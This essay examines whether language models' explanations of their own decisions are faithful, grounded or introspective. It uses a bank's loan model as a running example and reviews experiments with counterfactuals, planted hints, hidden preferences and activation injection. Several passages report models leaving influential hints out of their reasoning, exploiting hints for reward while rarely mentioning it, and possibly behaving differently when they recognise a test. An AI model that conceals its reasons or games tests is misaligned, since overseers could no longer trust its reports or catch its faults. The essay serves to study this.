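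An explanation is *faithful* if it agrees with what determines the behaviour it explains. If the decision was based on the applicant's postcode, an explanation that cites her income is unfaithful, however plausible it sounds. Unfaithful explanations can do harm because they make mistakes harder to catch. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers they supported were wrong.

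Authors use "faithfulness" in different ways. Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's underlying decision process. Many tests check only whether the words an explanation cites affect the answer. These standards can give different results. For example, "Her income was too low" may correctly identify what mattered in the application without showing anything about how the model got from the income to the refusal. So when two researchers report that a model's explanations are unfaithful, they may have found different faults.

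Even a faithful explanation can be true for the wrong reason. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to reject every applicant who earns less than £30,000 and accept everyone else. Separately, it fine-tunes the model to tell every rejected applicant, "Your income was below £30,000." This explanation is plausible and always faithful, but the model produces it by rote. If the bank later retrained the model to decide based on applicants' debt, and left the explanation training unchanged, the model would still tell rejected applicants that their incomes were too low.

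This explanation is faithful without being *grounded*. A grounded explanation is caused by the process it describes, rather than matching it by coincidence or by rote. Similarly, if Roxanne's petrol gauge were stuck on "full", it would still be right whenever the tank was full. People can give ungrounded explanations too. Some of Maier's participants correctly credited the swinging cord, but they may only have thought it a likely cause, since others who had also seen a useless hint credited that instead.

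Someone who only wants to know why the bank turned her down today may not care whether the model's explanation is grounded. Grounding matters more to someone who has checked the model's past explanations and wants to rely on the next one. Her checks cover only the model as it was then and the kinds of cases she looked at. If the explanations aren't grounded, she has less reason to expect them to change when the basis for the model's decisions changes.

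Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models lack access to their own processes. If they are right, a model's explanations can't be grounded, but some could still be faithful. Even a grounded explanation wouldn't show that the model had privileged access to itself if an outsider could work out an equally good one from a list of the bank's past decisions.

### Whether a model can testify

It isn't obvious that a language model can give testimony, if testimony is a statement that a speaker offers as true. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) notes that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack.

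Magnus doubts that it makes sense to trust a chatbot the way we ordinarily trust a speaker. When a student tells him that she is from Vermont, he takes for granted that she knows where she is from and is sincere. He argues that a chatbot can't be sincere, because sincerity means saying what one believes and a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense. For the same reason, it can't lie. He describes its output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

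Magnus also claims that a chatbot models only what people write, not the world they write about. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a model on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model was trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's training mixes games with everything else people have written about Othello, including Shakespeare's play. That difference may explain why a chatbot would play badly, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn something about a subject from text alone. Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 and are now old, but his point about sincerity doesn't depend on how many mistakes a model makes, since a very accurate system could also lack beliefs.

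Ori Freiman calls the output of such systems "quasi-testimony", because he places it somewhere between a person's word and the reading on an instrument. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, thinks the new category is unnecessary and argues that AI systems can testify. *The Turk Is Mechanical* instead proposes keeping the usual definition of testimony and treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, much as scientists use one thing as a model for reasoning about another.

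On Lackey's broad view, what a hearer reasonably takes from an act of communication can count as testimony whatever the speaker intended, but that leaves open whether a model communicates at all. Whether or not a model's explanation is testimony, the applicant must still decide whether to believe it. People often believe things that aren't testimony. Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it shows that an item is out of stock, though he doesn't think the website is sincere.

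### What could justify believing a model

The word matters more if we ask whether people may believe a model by default, because some arguments for believing speakers by default depend on what speakers are like. Burge's argument starts from the idea that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Language models produce intelligible messages in large numbers. If a model isn't a rational being, with beliefs and reasons of its own, then intelligibility is a weaker sign of a rational source, and a reader who knows that a model wrote the text can't rely on that sign.

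A defender of Burge could answer that the model learned from text written by rational people. That may justify accepting what the model says about the boiling point of water, which many of those people knew, but not its explanations of itself, because none of them knew why this model would turn down this applicant.

The assurance view relies on the speaker taking responsibility for the truth of what she says, so it seems to fit models even less well. A model can produce an apology when a user complains, but it isn't answerable to the user as a person would be. The bank could take responsibility for the explanation, but the applicant would then be trusting the bank, which may know no more than she does about what happened in the model's activations.

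Reid thought that people's natural trust is matched by a natural tendency to tell the truth. Chatbots may attract this trust without having the matching tendency. Heersmink and colleagues point out that chatbots write "I", respond to follow-up questions and seem to understand what people ask, so users can come to experience them as a "quasi-other", more than an object but less than a person. The more human a chatbot seems, the more people tend to trust it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt add in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) that users may treat fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it has no connection with accuracy.

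Even if a non-reductionist ignored these arguments and applied Presumptive Right to models, an informed applicant would still have a reason for doubt. If she knows that models learn to explain themselves from human explanations, she knows that this model might have given the same reason whatever had caused the decision. This knowledge is an undercutting defeater, and she would need evidence about the model to overcome it.

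Reductionism is easier to extend to models, since it doesn't require the source to be rational, sincere or answerable. It requires evidence that the source is reliable, and a good record can provide this for a model as it can for a thermometer. Lackey's condition on the speaker is similar, since it lets pupils learn about evolution from Stella, the creationist teacher who reliably repeats the textbooks. A model might be a good source on biology in the same way, but it has no textbook to repeat when it explains why it turned down a particular loan.

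Building a suitable record is harder than it sounds. Magnus calls it *calibration* when a reader uses the claims she can check to judge the claims she can't. This often works with an ordinary source, because it would be a strange coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where hers did. Chatbots are less predictable. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label that only a handful of papers use, it answered that it had no information. But if he first asked about a related, better-known argument, it could answer that quite well and then write several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible.

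Developers also keep changing their models, so a record may describe a version that no longer exists. A thousand correct answers about chemistry would give the applicant very little evidence about whether the model correctly explains its own decisions.

### The charge of inconsistency

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, thinks that people are too ready to dismiss what models write about themselves. He uses a distinction that Edward Craig introduced and Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, whose work on testimony came up earlier) developed. A *mere source*, such as a thermometer, provides information, and we ask only whether it works. An *informant* is a speaker whom we can challenge, correct and hold to standards. Petruzella's argument runs roughly as follows:

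1. On most subjects, people treat what models write as testimony. They argue with it, accept corrections and act on it.
2. In doing so they treat the model as an informant, and this commits them to judging its statements on their merits.
3. They stop doing this when a model makes a statement about its inner states, such as that it finds a problem interesting.
4. They stop because of the subject, without considering the particular statement.
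5. So their dismissal looks more like a convenient exemption than like caution.

It would be convenient because people might have moral obligations towards models that had feelings. Petruzella asks only that people evaluate models' statements about having feelings by the same procedures as other statements. He doesn't claim that models have feelings, or that we should believe them when they say they do.

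The second step is doubtful. Someone who types "that's wrong" to a chatbot may be treating it as an informant, or she may have learned that this produces a better answer, as rewording a search does. Petruzella replies that if people rely on a model's statements when they form beliefs, they have already given those statements some standing, and should do so consistently. But we also rely on thermometers, and nobody thinks this commits us to giving them standing on anything except temperature.

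Petruzella's argument about denials is stronger. Training shapes both a model's claims to have feelings and its denials, but people often explain away the claims as a product of training and accept the denials at face value. If developers have trained a model to deny having feelings, it will probably do so whether or not it has any, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Petruzella adds that even sincere denials can be wrong. People with depersonalisation disorder may report that they feel like automatons with no real inner life, although they clearly still have experiences.

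Petruzella himself sets out the main reply to his argument, which is that the two kinds of claim have different origins and allow different checks. Historians studied the evidence for the Battle of Hastings, their conclusions went into books, and the books went into the training text. The model's statement that the battle took place in 1066 is therefore connected, if imperfectly, to the battle itself. The training text also contains many descriptions of people's feelings, which can teach a model how to talk about feelings without giving it any information about its own.

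Petruzella answers that we accept people's reports of their own feelings, even though those don't come with an external route of this kind either. He also doubts that anyone trusts models on history because they have traced the route, and thinks people trust them because they can look up the answers. He agrees that this is a real difference and may justify treating the two kinds of statement somewhat differently, but he points out that people also take seriously factual claims they haven't checked or can't check.

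This last point is weaker than it looks. A model's confirmed claims about history can support its unchecked ones if they are similar enough, just as the astronomer's record with past eclipses supports her prediction for 2130. Its confirmed claims about history or chemistry can't support its claims to have feelings, and no one has a set of confirmed claims about models' feelings to compare them with. A hearer who treats claims about feelings differently from claims about history for this reason isn't prejudiced.

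Human reports of feelings have more support than those of language models. Each of us knows what pain is like and can see that other people are built like us, get hurt by the same things and react in similar ways. Petruzella replies that biological similarity matters only as a sign of whatever makes consciousness possible, and that a machine might have that too. It might, but until somebody knows what to look for, the similarity gives us a reason to believe people that we don't have for believing models.

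Petruzella suggests that researchers could check a model's reports indirectly, such as by testing whether they are consistent over time, fit its behaviour and correspond to something in its activations. He applies this approach to a sample statement in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 describes something that "feels like caring". He acknowledges that Claude also produced the analysis of the statement, so the analysis is open to the same doubts.

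Petruzella's classification suggests that how far such checks can go depends on the kind of claim. He separates reports about how a system operates, such as "I'm uncertain about this", from reports of preferences, feelings, and what it is like to be the system. A report of uncertainty is easy to test, because a model should be wrong more often when it reports being uncertain than when it reports being sure. A claim that there is something it is like to be the model has no such obvious consequence.

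When the bank's model gives an applicant's income as the reason for refusing her, its claim is of the more testable kind. The bank can resubmit the application with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. If the model also wrote that it was sorry to refuse her, changing the figures wouldn't show whether that was true.

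## Testing a model's explanation against its behaviour

An explanation implies how the model would have acted on a different input, so the bank can test the explanation by resubmitting an application with a higher income. Researchers call the changed input a *counterfactual*.

### A loan application with a new postcode

Suppose the model turns down an applicant who earns £24,000. It writes that her income is too low and that her postcode played no part in the decision. If this is true, raising her income should make a refusal less likely, and changing her postcode should make no difference. The bank submits each version of the application 30 times because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions.

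| Version of the application | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 27 |
| Income raised to £34,000 | 6 |
| Postcode changed to a wealthier district | 8 |

The explanation was right about income but wrong about the postcode. If the bank had changed only the income, it would have missed the error.

Running each version once would not have been enough to show whether the postcode mattered. If the postcode made no difference and the model refused 90% of the time in both districts, one run of each version would still give different decisions 18% of the time. If the postcode mattered as much as it does in the table, the two runs would give the same decision about 31% of the time.

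Showing that something *doesn't* matter is harder. If the applicant had no income, the model might refuse her wherever she lived and still use postcodes to decide closer cases. The bank would have to change the postcode on many applications, including borderline ones, and remove other clues to where the applicants live, such as the names of their children's schools.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to mistakes that models make without anyone provoking them. They asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range for the numbers the function could produce. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently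 misled it.

### Planted hints

Researchers can also plant an influence themselves, as Maier did with the swinging cord. They add a hint to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models whose chains of thought never mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so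 a longer explanation isn't necessarily more candid.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 academic questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints swayed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its swayed answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

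These figures depend heavily on how acknowledgements are identified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggestion, some methods agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. But final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning, which may explain the gap instead. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

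How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint can also be a poor predictor of how often it acknowledges another. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Gains from training models to do better on these tests can also fail to carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

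### Whether a reader could catch it

A chain of thought is *monitorable* if someone who reads it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Monitorability is different from faithfulness. Suppose the bank's model notes in its reasoning that the applicant lives in a poor district, but then gives only her income as the reason for refusing her. Its explanation is unfaithful, but an auditor who reads the reasoning can see that the district may have affected the decision. The auditor would have no sign of this if the model had left out the district and written only true things about her income.

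According to Young, Meek and colleagues drew this distinction and found that monitorability varied sharply between families of models. Baker and colleagues argued that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation exactly. But when Chen and colleagues trained models by rewarding the outcome, and the models learned to exploit hints to earn more reward, the models mentioned this in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. An auditor most wants to catch this sort of behaviour, and reading the chains of thought would hardly ever have helped to catch it here.

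### Whether explanations help anyone predict the model

Tests with hints look for something that an explanation leaves out, and they work only on models that hints can sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this weakness becomes rarer as models improve. They ask instead whether an explanation tells the reader anything useful.

Researchers gave 18 models descriptions of people, such as a patient's symptoms and age, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. A different model then predicted how the first would judge a similar person, once with the explanation and once without it. Most of the similar people came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

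Their measure is the *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the mistakes, so the NSG is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The predictors were models too, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a related experiment that included human users. Mayne and colleagues also count its results as positive.

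Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would do nothing again.

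On average, the explanations were much more useful for judgements about diabetes (an NSG of 42.8%) than for moral dilemmas (6.0%). A bank therefore can't assume a model that explains its medical judgements well will explain its lending decisions equally well.

### Hidden preferences

Researchers can compare a model's stated reasons with the right answer more directly if they choose the reasons themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100. If x stands for the value of an attribute, Macbeth chose the flat with the higher score:

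score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, but never showed the models the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices as Macbeth and the other characters, and used these to work out which weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights.

The stated weights correlated with the revealed ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Common sense can't explain this, because the preferences were arbitrary and Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer their preferences from their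 earlier choices, which they had made in other conversations.

A correlation of 0.54 is still fairly low, since the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the revealed ones. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

This is good evidence that the models had information about their own preferences, but it doesn't show how they used it. The same examples may have taught a model both to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to describe him as someone who likes them, without the description depending on the choice. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. An applicant wants to know about a single answer, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the experiment concerns stable preferences, not the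 computation behind one answer.

### When the behaviour changes

A grounded explanation should change when the process behind the decision changes, whereas one learned by rote would stay the same. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found explanations that did change. Their main experiment, on the model Qwen3-8B, went as follows:

1. They gave the model questions with and without a cue, such as a hint naming one of the answers, and recorded whether removing the cue changed its response.
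2. They trained the model to report these results when asked what would happen without the cue. During this training they also penalised it for changing its responses to the questions themselves.
3. Some responses changed anyway, so some of the recorded results were no longer true of the model.
4. They then tested it on new questions, and compared its reports with both its old behaviour and its new behaviour.

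Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for whether a user's stated role affected a refusal. No training example had described the new behaviour. When the researchers left out the penalty, the model's responses changed more, and its reports fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

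Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. The copies that most affected the model's answer also tended to most affect its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. So at least some of the same computation seems to produce both, as it would if the explanations were grounded. But these reports cover only what happens when somebody removes a cue that the question has already pointed out. The bank's applicant needs the model to find the cue itself, and 63% is not far above 50%.

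An explanation should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this on four leading models. Each had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason, and to rate its own discomfort from 1 to 7 with every action. In some runs, the model could use a tool described as resetting its internal state and relieving strain, though the tool did nothing. In others, it had a plain tool for checking the system's status.

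After the models used the soothing tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of them completed the task in any of 200 runs. The plain tool had much less effect. The soothing tool's description alone produced the full drop, and in two of the four models the effect persisted when they were told to ignore such language.

The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how the task is going. It is harder to tell whether they misreport the model's own state. The task stayed the same, but the text the model was processing changed, so its activations must have changed too. Szeider allows that the ratings may accurately track an internal state that wording can alter. Similarly, people who take a sugar pill sometimes report less pain, and their reports may be accurate.

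### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Nisbett and Wilson held that a person's report shows awareness of her reasons only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to language models. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the second model still predicted those features less accurately, the first was presumably using information the second lacked.

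Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Even so, the models weren't very good at predicting themselves. GPT-4o was right about its own answers 49.4% of the time after training, up from 32.6%, and models struggled to predict long answers, such as stories.

Even a model that predicts its answers perfectly may not be able to explain them. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a model asked to predict the second character of its answer could work out the answer internally and then read off that character. Similarly, a shopper might know that she would pick the right-hand stockings without knowing why.

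Song and colleagues disputed the result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, and found that models predict each other better the more alike they are. A model predicted itself no better than this similarity would lead us to expect. GPT-4o may have done worse than Llama simply because it is a different sort of model. My identical twin might guess my choices better than a stranger could, and if I can't guess them better than my twin, my accuracy is no evidence that I am looking inward.

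*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than that of other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But it argues that these experiments don't show that models are aware of how they process a question.

Song and colleagues asked models to report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), a model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

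Newer results are mixed. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models with no special training tasks such as predicting a particular word in their reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

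Song's objection applies to both studies. Mayne and colleagues deliberately took their substitute explanations from other model families, and Naphade and colleagues averaged over a varied group of models. Neither comparison shows that a model would outperform a closely related one.

Other 2026 work found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour, even over an unrelated model. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that, in the experiments it examined, a simple statistical classifier given only a numerical representation of the input words did as well as the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites similar evidence about models' ability to judge whether their own answers are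 right, in which predictors trained on many models' past answers did about as well as ones built for a particular model.

The positive results are small or open to Song's objection, so the case for privileged access is currently weak. This needn't matter much to the loan applicant, because an accurate explanation from the model is useful to her even if an outsider with the bank's records could have written it.

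### Objections to testing by behaviour

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' self-explanations. They make three main complaints:

- A model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input, so one changed answer proves little.
- Tiny edits can change an answer. If removing a comma is enough, a changed decision may have nothing to do with what the edit meant.
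- Removing words may not have the effect that the tester expects. Models sometimes go on identifying the sentiment of a text after all the words that express it have gone, and an unnatural edit can make a model refuse to answer.

A few months earlier, Mayne and colleagues had addressed some of these problems. They avoided unnatural edits by comparing real records, and they measured how much randomness limits prediction. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap between the explanations' score and 100%. The bank could also make some meaningless edits, such as adding a comma, and check whether changing the postcode alters more decisions than those edits do.

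So these complaints count against careless tests more than against testing itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an explanation is probably unfaithful if removing the words it cites leaves the answer unchanged. Their complaints have more force when someone wants to judge a single case. The applicant can't learn from an average over thousands of judgements whether her own explanation is misleading, and the bank would have to rerun her application to find out.

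Rare behaviour is harder to detect. Suppose the model ignores postcodes except in one application in 10,000. If the bank tests 30 applications chosen at random, it has only a 0.3% chance of including one of these. It would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. If the exception depends on an unusual combination of details, the bank's past applications may not contain it. Models also sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested. A model that behaved differently when it recognised a test would be like the employee who is honest only about the expenses that her office will check.

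For some explanations, the prompt contains nothing suitable to change. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have acted as it did because it suspected it was being tested, without writing this down. Unlike the postcode in the bank's case, that suspicion is not in the prompt, so nobody can edit it out.

Even an explanation that passes every test may be ungrounded. Changing the application can't show whether "Your income is too low" came from the model's own computation or from the habits of loan officers, because the model would make the same decisions and give the same explanation either way. Retraining the model and seeing whether its explanations change, as Guo and colleagues did, gives better but still indirect evidence.

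## Testing a model's explanation against its internal computation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

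The schoolbook method the model described also gives 95, so the answer didn't reveal that its explanation was wrong. The researchers found the mistake by looking at the model's activations. The model's training text contains many explanations of how people add, and presumably none of how this model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate.

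### Reading, changing and tracing activations

Researchers who have access to a model's activations can do three main things with them:

- *Read them.* A researcher records the activations while the model processes texts that she has already sorted, such as loan applications from rich and poor districts. She trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone, and then tests it on new applications.
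- *Change them.* She adds a pattern to the activations, removes one, or copies activations from one run into another, and sees whether the output changes.
- *Trace their effects.* She repeats such changes for many parts of the model, or estimates their effects with a quicker calculation, to find out which parts produce the output.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information. A model that has read a postcode may represent the district without using it in any decision. To find out whether the bank's model uses it, a researcher could replace the activations that represent the district with those for a wealthier district, leaving the text of the application unchanged. If the model then refuses less often, the district was affecting its decisions.

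The bank can learn much the same thing more easily by editing the postcode. Changing activations is more useful when the prompt contains nothing to edit. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, a researcher who can find the activations that represent this suspicion can weaken them and see what the model does.

None of this shows whether the model's explanation is grounded. For that, researchers also have to find out what causes the explanation.

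### Gregor Samsa's washing machines

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with a version of the hidden-preference experiment in which Macbeth chose between flats. One of their 100 characters, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on the characters' choices by adjusting only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

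*Decision performance* was the correlation between the random weights they had given the attributes and the ones that the model's choices revealed. *Faithfulness* was the correlation between the revealed weights and the ones that the model reported. They measured both at two points, or checkpoints, during training:

| Version of the model | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early (checkpoint 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
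| Late (checkpoint 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early version already made most of its choices as intended but described its preferences badly. The late version described them well, although it hadn't been trained to. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but not to report their preferences accurately. Two of them ended up with reports negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

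The researchers removed layers of the adapter one after another to see where the model stored its preferences. The late version's preferences were five or six layers earlier than the early version's. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the information is available early enough for the parts that produce words to use it. An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this. That model reported its preferences much more accurately when only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained than when all 40 were, and training only later layers didn't help.

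### Shared causes

If the late version's reports were grounded, the parts of the model that produced its choices should also have produced its reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained a further small adapter on top of the early version and another on top of the late version, using the same choices by one new character. They repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs. Both models in each pair chose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.9, but the one built on the early version had a faithfulness below 0.3 and the other had a faithfulness above 0.9.
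2. They turned each new adapter up gradually from off to full strength, and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. This is a form of *attribution patching*. They did it once for choices and once for self-reports.
3. They calculated how similar the two sets of estimates were. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 would mean no overall match.

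The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The researchers could calculate these figures without understanding the reports, so the method would still work on reports in a language none of them could read.

Attribution patching only estimates causal effects, so the researchers also tested the model on one task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

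If a report and the behaviour it describes share causes, that is evidence that the report is grounded, because it explains why the report would change when the behaviour does. If the same parts of the model produce Gregor's choices and the report of his preferences, altering those parts should alter both. A report produced by different parts may match the choices only by coincidence.

Even when a report and a decision share a cause, the report may not describe that decision accurately. Suppose a restaurant prints its menu from the recipes its cook follows. A new recipe will change both the menu and the food, but if the cook spills salt into tonight's soup, the menu won't show it. Similarly, a report based on Gregor's stored preferences may not reflect what happened in a particular choice.

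Another problem is that every faithful model came from the late version and every unfaithful one from the early version, so some other effect of longer training might explain the difference in similarity. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the early version alone. The characters it described more faithfully tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and the uncertainty range nearly reached zero.

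They acknowledge that the method separates groups of models better than individual ones. Scores varied a good deal within each group, with standard deviations of 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If both groups follow a bell curve, a score of 0.3 is about four times more likely to come from a faithful model, and a score of 0.1 about four times more likely to come from an unfaithful one. A single model's score is therefore useful evidence, but far from conclusive. A faithful model with a low score may be what they call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded.

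The setting is also very simple. Gregor's preferences are a weighted sum, with five weights that the researchers chose. No one specified the bank model's reasons for refusing a loan, and they may be nothing like a weighted sum.

### Injecting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey added patterns to a model's activations to test whether the model would report them. To find a pattern that represents bread, for example, he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

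He counted an answer as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning bread and then identified the concept, because a model that had already started writing about bread could have worked out from its own words that something was wrong. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injected patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

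A correct report is therefore good evidence of an injection. With no false reports in 100 trials, the true rate of false reports is probably below 3%, so a report has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. The absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so it barely lowers the probability of an injection.

In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When it succeeded, it often added details, such as how intense the thought felt, that Lindsey couldn't verify and thinks it may have made up.

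Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So its claim about its intentions depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text, which is a sign of grounding. The claim was still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

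### Injected thoughts and obsessive prompts

When a model reports an injection, it may be detecting that someone altered its activations, or only that something is unusual. Lindsey's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because both were true in every trial with an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without injecting anything.

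The researchers couldn't get access to Claude's activations, so they used models with public weights. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false reports and a fair number of correct ones. But both models often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. When the researchers let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance at telling manipulated text from an injected thought. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

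Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is irregular. This is a good reason to doubt that they can detect injections specifically, but it doesn't show that their reports are ungrounded. Someone who wakes up feeling ill may not know whether she has a virus or food poisoning, but she is still right that she feels ill. Similarly, if an obsessive prompt puts a model into an unusual internal state, the model may correctly report that something is unusual but misidentify the cause.

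Singh and colleagues count a grounded report as introspection only if the model also has a representation *about* its own internal state. They point out that a model could report injections accurately without one. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large. People reasonably rely on smoke alarms, which don't introspect either, and the applicant could rely on a grounded explanation whether or not the model introspected in this stronger sense.

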